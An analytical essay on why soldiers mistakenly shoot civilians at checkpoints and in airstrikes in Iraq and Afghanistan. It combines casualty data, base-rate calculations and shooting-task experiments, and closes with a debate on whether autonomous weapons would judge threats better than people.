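The figures for early 2006 are more reliable than those for earlier periods, which officials considered unreliable. Over eight weeks, US headquarters in Baghdad compiled more than 600 incidents, about 10 a day, including those in which nobody fired. About 5 percent ended in an Iraqi's death and 11 percent in an injury, or more than 30 dead and more than 60 injured. More than 70 percent of the incidents happened in daylight, so darkness was not the main problem, but without traffic counts nobody can tell whether a given car was safer by day. Soldiers sometimes judged the threat correctly. Chiarelli described a gunner near Fallujah who had fired the week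 before on a car that turned out to be full of explosives, and he thought many people would otherwise have died.

The leaked logs cover the longest period. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, went through them by hand and found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys from 2004 to 2009, most of them harmless. Soldiers reported killing 832 people, of whom 681 were civilians, 120 were insurgents and 31 were Iraqi soldiers or police. The logs are field reports, written mostly by low-ranking officers according to the Swiss picture agency Keystone-SDA, so the unit that had just killed a man was often the one that labeled him an insurgent.

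Insurgents therefore made up about 15 percent of the civilians and insurgents who died. If fewer than 2 percent of alarms were justified, the later steps of the drill seem to have screened out many harmless drivers before anyone died. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts deaths over six years and the second counts incidents over one. Counting deaths can also lower the insurgents' share, since shooting at a family by mistake can kill several civilians, while shooting a lone bomber kills one insurgent. Some of the 120 insurgents may also have fired first, in which case soldiers didn't need the warning drill to identify them.

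*Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reported military figures for about June 2009 to March 2010. In 95 shootings from convoys and checkpoints, American and NATO troops killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80, and none of the victims proved to be a danger. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, told his troops in a videoconference, "We've shot an amazing number of people". In a longer version of the remark, given in Talking Points Memo's *Candor*, he said that "to my knowledge" no vehicle in which soldiers had hurt someone held a suicide bomb or weapons, and that many had held families. He also said that he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to decide very fast in unclear situations.

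Such shootings could sometimes hit an attacker even if none of the 95 did. If 3 percent of them hit one, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance of finding none in 95. A general's knowledge also depends on how staff sort their reports. If soldiers shoot at a bomber and the bomb goes off, an officer might well file the event as an attack on the checkpoint and leave it out of the escalation-of-force shootings.

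Other counts for Afghanistan differ. The United Nations attributed 36 civilian deaths in 2009 to shootings from convoys and checkpoints by American, NATO and Afghan forces, down from 41 in 2008. McClatchy Newspapers' *Airstrikes kill fewer Afghans, but more dying on ground* reports that the number of Afghans killed in such incidents rose from 79 to 113 over the same two years. The McClatchy figures probably include the wounded, because the article compares them with combined totals for deaths and injuries. Neither the military's figures nor the UN's cover shootings by private security guards, who escorted many convoys.

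### Why a good warning sign is usually wrong

When attackers are rare, most people who show even a very good warning sign are harmless. These records therefore don't by themselves show that the soldiers were too quick to fire or badly trained, though some may have been.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that one in 1,000 cars approaching a checkpoint carries a bomb. The soldiers watch only for drivers who fail to slow down at the first signal, which 95 percent of bombers and 5 percent of other drivers do. Out of 100,000 cars, 100 carry bombs, and 95 of those fail to slow down. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cars. Of the 5,090 cars that fail to slow down, only 95, or 1.9 percent, carry bombs.

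The calculation is quicker in odds, which compare the number of bombers with the number of harmless drivers. Each cue multiplies the odds by the ratio of its frequency in the two groups:

new odds = old odds × (share of bombers with the cue / share of others with the cue)

The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. The first cue multiplies them by 95/5, or 19, which raises them to 19 to 999. A second cue of equal strength, such as a failure to react to a warning shot, multiplies them by 19 again if the two cues are independent. Independence here means that harmless drivers who missed the first signal are no more likely than other harmless drivers to miss the second. The odds are then 361 to 999, which is a 27 percent chance of an attack.

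Whether 27 percent is enough to justify shooting depends on the threshold, H / (H + A). If a wrongful shooting kills 3 people (H) and a missed bomber kills 10 (A), the threshold is 3/(3 + 10), or 23 percent. The probability is just above that for soldiers who have seen both cues and far below it for soldiers who have seen only one.

The steps of a warning drill are not independent. The driver with cataracts who could not see a soldier waving was not going to see the soldier's rifle either. A driver who thinks the first signal is meant for someone else may well think the same of the next one. Suppose 95 percent of bombers ignore the second signal, but so do 47.5 percent of the harmless drivers who missed the first. Ignoring the second signal then only doubles the odds of an attack, to 38 to 999, which is a 3.7 percent chance.

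The soldiers have seen the same behaviour in both versions. If they treat the two missed signals as separate evidence, they will believe the chance is above the threshold when it is really about a sixth of the threshold. They would need four doublings after the first cue, rather than one, to reach 23 percent, and they have only a few seconds before the car reaches them.

The answer changes just as much with the base rate, as the following illustrative figures show.

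| Cars carrying a bomb | After one cue | After a second, independent cue | After a second cue that only doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 27% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 28% |

On a road where one car in 100 carries a bomb, two overlapping cues are enough to raise the chance that a car is carrying one above the 23 percent threshold, but on a quiet road even two independent cues leave it far below. A single drill for every checkpoint doesn't account for this difference unless commanders change the drill when the danger changes. Soldiers do adjust for it, using what they remember of recent attacks, and how well they do so depends on how people perceive hostile intent.

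A second cue would be more useful if it did not depend on whether the driver understood the first signal. Chiarelli wanted gunners to count the people in the car, because few if any suicide car bombers in Iraq had carried a passenger. If, again for illustration, half of harmless cars carry passengers and only one bomber in 50 does, a gunner who sees passengers should divide the odds of an attack by 25. For a car that has ignored two signals, the chance falls from 3.7 percent to about 0.15 percent. The car in Ramadi had eleven people in it. Gunners may not be able to count heads through a windscreen at 100 metres, however, and Chiarelli admitted that the advice was easy for a general in a palace to give.

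### What a mistake costs

The 23 percent threshold depends on the estimates of the two harms. Three deaths per wrongful shooting is about right for a car with a family in it, but the 95 Afghan shootings killed 30 people, an average of about a third of a death per shooting. If H is 0.32 and a missed bomber still kills 10 people, the threshold drops to 3 percent, and two overlapping cues are just enough to justify firing. Counting the 80 wounded would raise the threshold again.

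The formula also assumes that firing always prevents the attack, but a bomber may detonate anyway or have enough speed to reach the checkpoint. If firing works half the time, it saves 5 lives on average instead of 10. If firing on a harmless vehicle would kill three people, the threshold becomes 3/(3 + 5), or 38 percent.

Commanders came to believe that wrongful shootings also produced new attackers. Chiarelli thought these shootings were one reason the Iraqi insurgency kept replacing its losses. Command Sergeant Major Michael Hall, the senior NATO enlisted man in Afghanistan, said many detainees at the Bagram prison had joined the insurgents after troops shot people they knew.

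Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested this belief in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. They matched reports of attacks in each Afghan district with NATO data on 4,077 civilian casualties between January 2009 and March 2010. The number of civilians hurt in a district varies far more from one fortnight to the next than the level of fighting does, and the researchers treated much of that variation as chance. They also compared districts with similar past trends in violence. After NATO-led troops hurt civilians in a district, insurgent violence there rose in the following weeks and stayed higher for up to six months. Casualties in neighbouring districts had a much smaller effect, and the reaction was almost entirely in areas populated by the Pashtun, the ethnic group that dominates the Taliban. The researchers conclude that people were avenging family and neighbours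 more than responding to news from elsewhere.

The size of the effect is less clear. The paper's abstract gives one extra violent incident over six weeks in an average district after a typical case of civilian harm, while the introduction gives six. Jacob Shapiro, one of the researchers, gave a figure closer to the abstract's when he presented the work in Washington. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, avoiding ten average incidents in Helmand province would mean six fewer attacks on US personnel and one fewer American casualty.

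In the formula, that adds a tenth of a casualty for each incident, which raises H from 3 to 3.1 and the threshold from 23 to 24 percent. This counts only Americans, and the extra attacks would harm Afghans too. Most of the casualties in the study also came from causes other than escalation of force, which accounted for 11 percent of the women and children whom NATO-led troops killed or injured. Still, the estimate suggests that later attacks should not change the decision about a particular car very much, because most of the harm from shooting a harmless family is to the family itself.

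For Iraq, Condra and colleagues found no lasting effect. Earlier work by two of them had found a brief rise in violence after troops killed civilians, which they attributed to civilians giving troops less information about insurgents. Chiarelli's theory about recruitment therefore has better support in Afghanistan than in Iraq, the country he was talking about. The researchers suggest this may be because insurgents in Afghanistan were short of fighters, whereas those in Iraq were held back mainly by civilians informing on them.

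### Did new procedures reduce the shootings?

If the drill was part of the problem, changing it should have changed the results. In both wars, commanders changed the procedures for their own reasons, so researchers can compare the figures before and after, much as they would in a natural experiment.

US forces in Iraq began trying harder to avoid these shootings in mid-2005, a few months after they killed the Italian officer Nicola Calipari. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that people widely saw these efforts as successful. In April 2006, Chiarelli ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty in an escalation-of-force incident. That year the army also made videos to teach soldiers that a driver who looks like a suicide bomber may be a distracted mother with a car full of children. It tested lasers to get drivers' attention and worked with the Iraqi government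 on a campaign to tell people how to behave at checkpoints. In an April 2006 handbook that Truthout quotes, David Petraeus, then a lieutenant general, told leaders to "shape situations to minimise the tough calls".

By the military's count, deaths fell from an average of seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. In the week of 11 to 17 June, there were about 50 incidents and only one injury nationwide.

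*US shot or killed 429 Iraqi civilians in the last year* (2007), a blog post that quotes Nancy Youssef's reporting for McClatchy, gives leaked military statistics for the year from July 2006. US soldiers killed or wounded 429 civilians at checkpoints or near patrols and convoys, and fired warning shots in 3,200 incidents. That is about eight civilians killed or wounded a week, which is not directly comparable with the figure of one death a week because it includes the wounded.

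| Period in Iraq | Source | Civilians killed per week | Civilians killed or wounded per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2005 | Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis | – | over 19 |
| 2005 | Macdonald | 7 | – |
| 2005 | Truthout (leaked logs) | just under 6 | – |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | Stars and Stripes | about 4 | over 11 |
| June 2006 | Macdonald | 1 | – |
| July 2006 to mid-2007 | *US shot or killed 429 Iraqi civilians in the last year* | – | about 8 |
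| May 2006 to December 2009 | Truthout (leaked logs) | just under 2 | – |

On both measures, the shootings were less than half as frequent after mid-2006 as in 2005. The fall looks real, since both the leaked logs and the official briefings show it. But it was smaller than the drop from seven to one that the military announced, because June 2006 was an unusually good month.

Incidents seem to have fallen much less than deaths. If the unnamed official was right, there were about 77 incidents a week in 2005. There were more than 70 a week in early 2006 and about 50 in the one week of June. Deaths per 100 incidents fell from about nine to five and then to about two. On these figures, cars alarmed the soldiers nearly as often as before, but fewer of these alarms ended with a driver's death. This is what one would expect if the reforms improved soldiers' responses more than their judgment of drivers.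 More diligent reporting of harmless incidents would also lower the ratio, but not the number of deaths.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from rules. Chiarelli insisted that he was not changing the rules of engagement but giving soldiers more tools and better preparation. New warning steps, training, lasers, public information and investigations all arrived within about a year. Deaths had also already fallen to four a week in the month he was appointed, so he cannot be credited with the whole decline.

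A gunner who knows that a senior officer will investigate any serious injury may hold his fire a little longer, or his unit may be less willing to report one. Youssef noted that rotating units often kept their own systems for recording civilian deaths, and that soldiers had failed to report several deaths. A unit that does not stop after a shooting cannot report it accurately even if it wants to. The Los Angeles Times' *Shots to the Heart of Iraq* describes a July 2005 shooting in which soldiers killed one passenger in a car, wounded another, hit the driver, an Iraqi police general, in the head with bullet fragments, and drove on without stopping.

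Outside groups had the same doubts at the time. In *Rights Groups Urge US to Release Statistics on Iraqi Casualties* (2006), Sarah Holewinski, director of the Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict, asked to see the data behind the claimed fall. The military had not released a breakdown of where and how the deaths occurred.

Changes in the war also affected the number of casualties, which rose from 26 in August 2006 to 41 in September as US troops moved into some of Baghdad's most troubled neighbourhoods, and rose again when more troops arrived in 2007. More patrols on busier roads mean more encounters with drivers, even if each encounter is no more dangerous. If a unit doubles its checkpoints and the number of shootings stays the same, each approaching car is half as likely to be shot at as before. The published figures for these wars cannot show such a change because they do not count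 the cars that passed without incident.

The Afghan experience was more discouraging. McChrystal took command in mid-2009 and issued directives to reduce civilian deaths. According to UN researchers, civilian casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 percent that year, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. But deaths from convoy and checkpoint shootings barely changed. The UN counted 36, down from 41, and the military counted at least 30 in roughly nine months, a rate of about 40 a year.

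A likely reason is that an order can do more to change a decision about an air strike than one at a checkpoint. A commander considering an air strike can often wait, ask for more information or refuse. At a checkpoint, a gunner, usually of junior rank, decides with a car coming towards him. He already had orders not to shoot harmless people, and a stricter version does not help him recognise one. The findings of Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis fit this explanation. It found that directives worked better when they dealt with the factors that led to civilian casualties, and that some had inadvertently taken away nonlethal options. It also found little sign that US forces' lessons from these shootings in Iraq had reached Afghanistan.

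The flat numbers may hide some progress. The force was growing, so a steady total could mean fewer shootings per soldier. Counting also improved. The NATO-led force at first had only incomplete estimates, but its commander created a casualty tracking cell in 2008, and standard procedures for counting followed in 2009 (Gregory 2022, *Calibrating violence*). Reliable figures start only in 2009, so better reporting may look like more shooting in a comparison with 2008. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of the deaths that the force caused, mentions new directives on oncoming vehicles but finds only preliminary evidence that these and other changes worked.

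Totals for the whole war are also a poor guide to the effect of any single rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghan civilian deaths caused by allied forces rise* (2010) gives NATO's figures for the first ten months of 2009 and of 2010. Incidents in which NATO troops killed or wounded civilians fell from 440 to 395, but deaths rose from 144 to 160. Deaths from fixed-wing aircraft fell from 54 to 19, while deaths from mistaken helicopter attacks rose from 3 to 37, an increase a US official attributed to hard fighting. The total doesn't show either change or what happened at checkpoints.

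Restraint could also let more attackers through. In Afghanistan, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties in the available data as efforts to protect civilians took hold. This is encouraging evidence against the idea that restraint led to more soldiers being killed, although it covers all kinds of operations, not checkpoints in particular.

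None of these figures include the effect of deterrence. If a drill that has soldiers wait longer before firing encouraged more bombers to try, the base rate would rise and the drill would perform worse than in its first months. The reforms would also have prevented attacks that are missing from the figures if better barriers and lights discouraged bombers.

Commanders could have learned more by introducing the changes in stages. If half of the units in a district had received lasers three months before the others, with the same training and reporting, comparing them would have separated the effect of the lasers from that of the war. But Chiarelli told Stars and Stripes that he wanted every gunner to have a laser if they worked.

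## How fear, expectation and bad information distort decisions to shoot

Soldiers often misread warning signs, which the calculation about rare attackers doesn't take into account. Fear, tiredness and the expectation of an attack can change what they see and how soon they fire, and a wrong report can mislead even a calm soldier.

CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. More accurate weapons would not have prevented those casualties, because the soldiers hit the people they were aiming at. CNA does not say how many cases the figure is based on. It may come from a 2011 study of several hundred incidents that CNA analyst Larry Lewis (2014) mentions in *Improving Lethal Action*, but outsiders cannot check that study.

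### Expecting an attack

On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at a mountain observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks, perhaps to improve a fighting position. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and had once fired from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence.

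An hour later the district police told the unit that it had killed one girl and wounded four others. The five were aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry it. The soldiers also seem to have miscounted, since they saw four people but hit five.

Cutting grass explains the digging, the bare heads and the metal object, which had looked like three separate signs of an enemy position. Soldiers at a checkpoint face the same problem when they treat two missed signals as independent evidence.

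After a week of daily attacks, the soldiers were right to expect another. That expectation should raise their estimate of the threat once, before they look at the ridge. It does more damage if it also changes what they see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start with a 20 percent chance that the people are fighters. A calm observer reports a weapon for 90 percent of armed people and 10 percent of people carrying tools. His report of a weapon multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the chance to 69 percent. An observer who expects an attack might report a weapon for 95 percent of armed people and 50 percent of people carrying tools. His report multiplies the odds by only 1.9, which raises the chance to 32 percent. A commander who doesn't know which observer he has will still act as if the chance were 69 percent.

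Holding a gun may have a similar effect. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller describes experiments in which students held either a gun or a ball while judging what men in pictures were carrying. The students holding the gun were more likely to see guns.

### How a report loses its doubts

The soldiers who called for the attack in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 relied on other people's descriptions of the scene, whereas the people who misread the scene in Kunar were looking at it themselves. Lewis reconstructs the Uruzgan case from the military's own investigation.

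A US Special Forces team had flown in with Afghan soldiers and police and was waiting for daylight to begin a search. There were intelligence reports that the enemy was going to attack. A Predator drone then detected two SUVs driving towards the team and followed them for three and a half hours. In that time, a pickup truck joined them, the vehicles changed direction several times and the passengers stopped to pray. By the end they were about 12 kilometres from the team.

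The drone's crew sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. At another base, analysts trained to interpret drone video watched the same footage and typed what they saw into a text chat. The ground team's headquarters in Kandahar could read the chat, but the team could not. Only the crew could speak to the team, and it changed what the analysts had written when it passed the information on.

| Subject | What the analysts reported | What the crew told the team |
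|---|---|---|
| Young people in the vehicles | Children, also described as "adolescents" | "Teenagers", and later "military aged males" |
| Direction of travel | Apparently leaving the area | Possibly moving round to the team's flank |
| Weapons in one particular vehicle | None | The analysts had seen two |

The analysts reported three possible weapons over the three and a half hours, and they did not think the convoy was plainly harmless. But the team heard a more threatening account than the analysts had given. The team called for a strike after another intelligence report suggested an ambush. Helicopters hit the vehicles with missiles and then fired rockets at individual people. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. There were 23 civilian casualties.

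The crew seems to have wanted to fire. When the analysts mentioned children, someone in the crew replied, "I really doubt that 'children' call". Someone also said the truck would make "a beautiful target". The military's investigation concluded that there had been no urgent need to attack the vehicles.

Better judgment by the team leader would have helped only if he had questioned the report. A formula given the same inputs would have done no better, since "two weapons, adult men, moving to the flank" would score as a threat on almost any scale. Lewis suggests considering whether to let analysts speak directly to the team on the ground, which would at least have let the team hear the analysts' doubts.

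A wrong report can also override a correct observation. Near Basra in March 2003, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered if they were looking at allied identification panels. They asked their controller, who said there were no friendly forces nearby. According to CNA, they then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find. They attacked the vehicles, which belonged to a British unit, killing one soldier and wounding four.

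Paul Taylor, a policing researcher at the University of Colorado Denver, measured how information from a dispatcher affects officers' decisions to shoot in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. He put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator and randomly varied what the dispatcher told them. In one version, the suspect pulled out a phone. Sixty-two percent of the officers who had heard that he might have a gun shot him, as Inlander's *Study* reports, compared with 6 percent of those who had heard that he seemed to be holding a phone.

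The officers had good reason to believe the dispatcher, because a report of a gun usually does make a gun more likely, and they had no way to tell that this report was wrong. The gap of 56 percentage points is far larger than most effects of race or tiredness in comparable experiments. This suggests that police forces could prevent more mistaken shootings by telling officers when a report is uncertain than by trying to improve how well officers recognize weapons.

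### Bad feelings at checkpoints

Soldiers at checkpoints had little information from others and often relied on a feeling. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* summarises Thomas Gregory's study of 154 declassified reports on checkpoint incidents in Iraq. The American Civil Liberties Union had obtained the reports through a freedom of information request. Soldiers read hostility into ordinary behaviour such as drifting into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact, walking erratically or getting upset when stopped. Even when investigators asked only for facts, soldiers talked about gut instincts, bad feelings and a tense atmosphere.

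Many soldiers were uneasy around any man of fighting age, especially where there had been earlier attacks. Gregory argues that assumptions about race and gender made Middle Eastern men seem dangerous before they did anything. In more than three quarters of the incidents, investigators found that the soldiers had acted within the rules on hostile intent. Gregory concludes that stricter rules of engagement would not solve the problem and that armies need to address these assumptions.

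The reports are good evidence that soldiers relied on feelings, but weaker evidence that the feelings caused the shootings. A soldier who has killed someone has a reason to describe his fear, because the rules allow force against a perceived threat. Like the casualty figures, the files leave out cars that passed safely, so nobody can calculate how often a bad feeling was wrong. If vague rules let a feeling count as evidence of hostile intent, more specific rules could still help. *Peace Science Digest* says that tighter rules would probably reduce the killings, though they would leave the prejudice in place.

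### Shooting experiments and the effect of race

Experiments can separate the effect of race from other differences between encounters. In the best-known task, the player sees a man on a screen, standing in a street, park or station. The player presses one button to shoot if the man has a gun and another if he has something harmless, such as a wallet or phone.

In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues gave this task to 124 Denver police officers, 127 Denver civilians and 113 officers from 14 states. Each player saw 25 Black and 25 white men, each man once armed and once unarmed, and had 850 milliseconds to respond. Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for failing to shoot him. They earned 5 points for holding fire on an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him. In the earlier formula, H is 25 points and A is 50, so a player who wants the highest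 score should shoot whenever the chance that the man is armed is above a third.

The researchers calculated two scores from the share of armed men each player shot (hits) and the share of unarmed men (false alarms):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the player is better at telling guns from other objects. A lower c means the player needs less evidence before shooting. The error rates in the last column of the table are approximate because they are converted back from average scores.

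| Group | d′ (Black / white targets) | c (Black / white targets) | Unarmed men shot (Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers from 14 states | 3.42 / 3.43 | .014 / .009 | 4% / 4% |
| Denver officers | 3.54 / 3.50 | −.032 / .006 | 4% / 4% |
| Denver civilians | 3.12 / 3.24 | −.087 / −.026 | 7% / 5.5% |

The civilians needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man. The Denver officers showed a smaller difference that could be due to chance, and the officers from 14 states showed none. Both groups of officers were better than the civilians at spotting guns. But race affected how quickly all three groups decided. The officers from 14 states took 648 milliseconds to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man and 635 for an unarmed white man. Officers in this group from larger cities and areas with more violent crime showed more of this bias in speed. Correll and colleagues think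 training helps officers overrule a stereotype but doesn't get rid of it.

That control may depend on having enough time. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that when players have only 630 milliseconds to respond, racial bias shows up more reliably in whom they shoot, while with 850 milliseconds it tends to show up in their reaction times instead. Findings also differ on who is affected. *Pulling away from the trigger* found that players were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, but found no racial difference for unarmed men. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, police and civilians responded faster and more accurately to armed Arab men than to armed white men.

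The experiment most similar to the checkpoints Gregory describes tested American military cadets. Heller reports that they mistook tools for guns more often after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. This supports Gregory's explanation, but the police results suggest that suitable training might reduce the errors.

### Tiredness, stress and training

Fatigue weakens the self-control that keeps stereotypes from affecting decisions. In *When Fatigue Turns Deadly*, Ma, Correll and colleagues (2013) tired some of 77 students with a long concentration test before the shooting task. These students showed more racial bias in their reaction times but not in their errors. A second study linked bias among police recruits to how much they had slept. An earlier survey of 303 US officers found clinical levels of sleep deprivation in 41 percent.

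Lack of sleep can also weaken resistance to a bad order. Heller cites a study in which 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as fighters. Mental fatigue also makes mistaken shots more likely. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, which Heller also cites, soldiers fired wrongly more often after 49 minutes of a demanding mental task. The overall rate of wrong shots was about 40 percent, which the paper links to the repetitive shooting task. Firing repeatedly makes it harder to hold fire, but soldiers at a checkpoint rarely fire that way, so the rate may not apply there.

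Fear seems to affect how quickly people respond more consistently than how accurately they identify targets. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel threatened with an electric shock were no worse at telling friends from enemies, but they responded sooner and with less confidence. When the images were unclear, they were more likely to shoot both enemies and friends.

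More realistic tests produce more errors. In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) sent 122 Canadian officers to a staged call at an apartment, wearing vests that could shock them if they were "shot". Their heart rates reached about 150 beats a minute, and 27 percent made at least one error in using lethal force. Officers with stronger stress reactions made more errors, while training and experience had mixed effects. In the simulations in *Heart rate of fire*, people fired on someone harmless in about a fifth of the scenarios that required a clear choice to shoot or hold fire. These rates are errors per scenario, so they can't be compared directly with the 4 percent for unarmed men in the button-pressing task.

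Some training does seem to work. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, studied two dozen people on a military close-combat course who fired painful but nonlethal rounds at each other. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, but afterwards they underestimated its length by 13 minutes and thought far fewer rounds had hit them than really had. After the course they were less likely to fire on an unarmed person, which is encouraging, though the group was small. Where people look may be part of the skill. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions to attention on the object in the suspect's hand.

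It is hard to know how well these experimental findings apply to real encounters. Officers hit almost 90 percent of their targets in annual tests on a range, but Baldwin and colleagues cite hit rates of 14 to 38 percent in real shootings. Half the men in Correll's task were armed, a much higher share than among the people soldiers and police meet. If only 20 in 1,000 were armed and officers kept the same error rates, they would shoot about 19 armed people and 39 unarmed ones. Officers would presumably be more cautious if guns were that rare, but the experiment cannot show how much more. Real officers can also take cover, ask a question or wait, while participants in the task could only press one of two buttons. Records of real encounters include those choices, but race is so closely linked with neighbourhood and crime in them that its separate effect is hard to measure. The experiments are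 therefore better evidence that race, stress and wrong information can change a decision than of how many deaths each one causes.

### A machine with nothing to fear

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot could make better decisions than a soldier about when to shoot because it does not need to shoot to save itself. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, but if a robot waits and is wrong, the army loses a machine.

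The threshold formula supports the part of this argument about danger. In the earlier checkpoint example, with 3 deaths from a wrongful shooting and 10 from a missed bomber, the threshold was 23 percent. Suppose 8 of those 10 would have been soldiers at the checkpoint. If a robot replaces them, a missed bomber kills 2 and the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent. An estimated 27 percent chance of an attack would be grounds for the soldiers to fire, but not for the robot to.

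The threshold for shooting is just as high if a soldier operates the robot from behind a wall a kilometre away. It rises from 23 to 60 percent because people are out of danger, whether a person or a program makes the decision. To find out what automation adds, an army would have to compare an autonomous robot with a remotely controlled one that has the same cameras and armour.

Removing the danger to operators doesn't always produce restraint. The Predator crew in Nevada had nothing to fear from the convoy in Uruzgan, yet it passed on the most threatening version of what the analysts saw. The team that called for the strike believed it was in danger, so the case does not refute Arkin, but fear for one's own life cannot explain the crew's behaviour. Lewis also cites an analysis that found drone strikes in Afghanistan had ten times the civilian casualty rate of strikes by manned aircraft. The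 two kinds of strike may have had different targets, and the analysis attributed the higher rate to poor training, complicated communications and too little awareness of the area around the target. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators are careful when they are safe.

Arkin's point also applies less when a robot is protecting someone. If a robot escorting a convoy fails to recognize an attack, the passengers can still be killed, so the mistake is as harmful as it would be with a human escort.

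Heller argues more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions, and that no such soldier exists. He discusses a Human Rights Watch example in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. The critics assume that the soldier will recognise her fear and see that the children are playing. Heller asks the reader to imagine instead a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified and has just seen a friend die. This soldier could easily mistake her fear for anger and shoot.

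CNA reports that an observer at a 2017 UN meeting worried that an autonomous weapon could not tell when an apparent fighter was mentally ill, and that US soldiers in Afghanistan had already made this mistake. They had killed several people who seemed to be a threat but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

Heller is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers, and what happened in Kunar and Uruzgan supports him. But some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says the participants in a 2002 version of the shooting task were police officers who mistakenly shot Black suspects far more often than white ones. The 2007 paper by Correll and colleagues does not list that study among earlier experiments on officers, and the officers it tested showed little or no racial bias in deciding whether to shoot.

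Heller also judges soldiers and machines by different standards. He compares a tired, frightened soldier of today with a machine he expects to exist eventually. A fair test would use a real machine with a dirty lens, training data full of other people's mistakes and a wrong report from headquarters. Heller accepts that machines will not read intentions as people do and that in some situations only a human is likely to obey the law. He replies that having an ability is different from using it under fire, but this leaves open how often soldiers do use it.

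In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they attacked the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires judging intent and context, which he says AI does not do. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

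His own case fits that argument poorly. He had experienced men, good equipment and several reports that agreed, and his judgment still failed. A machine with the same reports might well have fired too. Software could have detected a contradiction only if it had a conflicting source, such as a reliable record of where the other Rangers were. That better information would help either a person or a machine.

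The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan are better evidence for Ramos's view. They had orders to attack and a briefing that described armed men, but after they had fired, they noticed the colour of some clothes and stopped. Somebody could have programmed a machine to look for that colour, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

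## Where fixed rules fail

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book helped make the case for formulas, gave the standard example of how a good one can go wrong. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor broke his leg this morning. The colleague should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs. The term "broken-leg case" comes from this example.

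### Facts that have no place in the rule

Formulas leave such facts out for a good reason. If one person in 10,000 has a freshly broken leg, a data set of 1,000 people will probably contain none, so nobody can calculate a weight for it. Adding it would also correct only about one prediction in 10,000, which a designer looking at average accuracy would hardly notice. But there are many kinds of rare fact, and if 100 of them each occur independently in one case in 1,000, nearly 10 percent of cases contain at least one.

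Meehl's example is unusually clear because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and everyone agrees that a broken leg will keep someone from going to the cinema. A soldier's feeling that a driver looks wrong can't be checked in the same way, and people don't all agree on what it implies about the driver. The example therefore doesn't show that people should be free to override a rule whenever they see an exception.

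Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes a harder case in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a sniper team on a ridge near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of about five or six came up from a village with two goats and walked a long loop around the soldiers, glancing at them. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it was a radio. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. Nobody on the team had suggested shooting her. Scharre believes the law would have allowed it, and that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy fighters would have shot her.

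Part of the legal claim is correct. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and telling an attacking force where its target is counts as direct participation. The law sets no minimum age. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts in its 2009 guidance on direct participation that even children too young to be lawfully recruited may lose their protection this way.

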